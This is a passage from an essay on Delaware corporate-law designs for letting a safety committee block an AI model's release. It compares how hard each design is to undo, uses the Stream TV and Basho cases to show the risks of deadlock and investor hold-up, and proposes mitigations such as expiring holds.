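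If a board resolution has instead delegated the decision to the committee, the chief executive must wait, but the four directors can undo the hold at a single meeting. They have to meet because section 141(f) lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents. By default they can meet by video, after whatever notice the bylaws require. The three opponents cannot block the meeting by staying away, because four directors are a quorum. Withdrawing the committee's authority and approving the release takes four votes if all seven directors attend, and three if only the four do. A stockholder who wanted a court to restore the hold would need evidence of an improper motive, as in *Hollinger*.

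Under the certificate in the third design, a hold lasts until two committee members vote to lift it, or until six of the seven directors and an outside investor agree to lift it. The investor's approval right comes from a single special share. Changing the committee's mandate or membership also requires the agreement of six directors and the investor.

The four directors are now two votes short. Their easiest option is to persuade one of the two committee members who voted for the hold, because the committee could then lift it 2 to 1. Otherwise they need to win over two of their three opponents and the investor.

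Amending the certificate would be no easier. Under section 242(b)(4) of the Delaware Code (*Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*), a company can change a supermajority requirement in its certificate only by that same supermajority. An amendment would therefore need the votes of six directors, followed by the stockholders' vote, the investor's consent and a filing with the state. A majority of stockholders could replace the opposing directors to get the six votes, but they would still need the investor's consent.

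The certificate should list every change that needs the investor's consent, including a merger. The default class vote under section 242(b)(2) covers less than an investor might expect. JD Supra reports that the Delaware Supreme Court found the vote did not cover the loss of stockholders' ability to sue directors for breaching the duty of care, because that ability was not a special right of the class.

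If the company ignored the hold, the investor could ask a court to stop the release. Other stockholders could probably sue too, because Delaware courts treat the certificate as a contract between the company and its stockholders.

| | Advisory committee | Board resolution | Certificate and approval right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can undo the hold | The chief executive | Four directors, or three if only four attend | Two committee members, or six directors and the investor |
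| Steps needed | None | One board meeting | One committee vote, or a board vote and the investor's consent |
| Likely time | Hours | A day to a week | Days if they agree, with no limit if they don't |
| Who could sue to enforce the hold | Nobody | In practice only the company, whose board wants the release | The investor and probably other stockholders |

### What the strongest design costs

The third design can leave a company unable to act, even in a crisis. When Stream TV's outside directors approved the transfer to its lenders, the company had missed payroll and could not pay its debts. The brothers who ran it controlled the Class B shares and opposed the deal. Valihura accepted no exception for an insolvent company. If an AI developer were running out of money, one investor might similarly be able to block the release it needed to survive.

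A slow decision can also cause harm. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in an old model and the new model would fix it. The directors can meet by video within hours, but the investor may have to hire experts before it can decide whether to consent.

The investor may also use the veto for its own benefit. In 2012 a fund called Georgetown bought shares in Basho Technologies, a database company, and with them the right to block new stock ranking equal to or above its own. Another investor then offered $10 million. Georgetown refused consent, and Basho negotiated a loan from Georgetown instead. By early 2013 Basho was so short of money that it accepted financing giving Georgetown full control.

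Laster (2018), in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, found this financing unfair. He ordered Georgetown and its head to pay about $17.5 million, and held them and a colleague liable for another $2.8 million over their later conduct. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019), but Basho had gone into liquidation three years earlier. An investor with a safety veto could likewise refuse consent until the company offered it cheap shares or early access to the model.

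A similar lawsuit might now be harder to win. Laster held Georgetown to a duty of fairness because its blocking rights and Basho's need for cash gave it effective control. Section 144 of the Delaware Code now requires a controlling stockholder to have a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the directors, or at least a third of the votes together with enough managerial power to match majority control. An investor with one special share would meet none of these tests. The certificate should state the investor's duties and the permitted grounds for refusal, because a court might not supply them.

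Mistakes can also become permanent. A threshold based on computing power might miss dangerous models once developers learn to train them with less of it. If the investor refuses every amendment, or dissolves without a successor, the company may have no way to correct the threshold. The committee could also misjudge a model, and an unnecessary hold could deprive the public of something useful, such as a better tool for finding security flaws.

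Courts may correct a mistake too late. In the Stream TV case, an injunction protected the transfer from December 2020 until June 2022, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided that the Class B stockholders should have had a vote. A wrongful release of an AI model could do all its damage in that time.

### Making a strong veto easier to live with

Expiry dates would help with deadlock and outdated rules. A hold could expire after 90 days unless the committee voted to renew it and gave current reasons. Releasing the model automatically on day 91 would reward management for waiting, so the company should have to request a new vote before then and keep the model on hold until the committee or the board decides. The investor's approval right could also expire after five years unless the stockholders renewed it. That would let the company correct a bad design, though opponents of the veto could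 wait for it to expire.

The certificate could require the investor to answer within five working days and give safety reasons for any refusal. Silence could count as consent, because six directors would already have voted for release. The investor could lose the share if it bought a stake in a competitor, and the certificate could name a successor in case the investor dissolved.

A company could also give the investor the narrower role of enforcing the procedure without judging the model. The certificate would allow a release over the committee's objection only after five directors had voted for it, published their reasons and waited ten days. The investor could ask a court to stop a release that skipped a step. The company would not need the investor's consent, so the investor could not demand favors in return for it.

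In the seven-director example, the four directors would then need one more vote. They could persuade an opponent, or a majority of stockholders could replace one. This is a weaker barrier than the investor's veto, but it is much less likely to paralyze the company or make it depend on one outsider's honesty. It suits a company with several directors who are willing to resist management. If a founder or another controlling stockholder can replace those directors at will, the full veto may be worth those risks.
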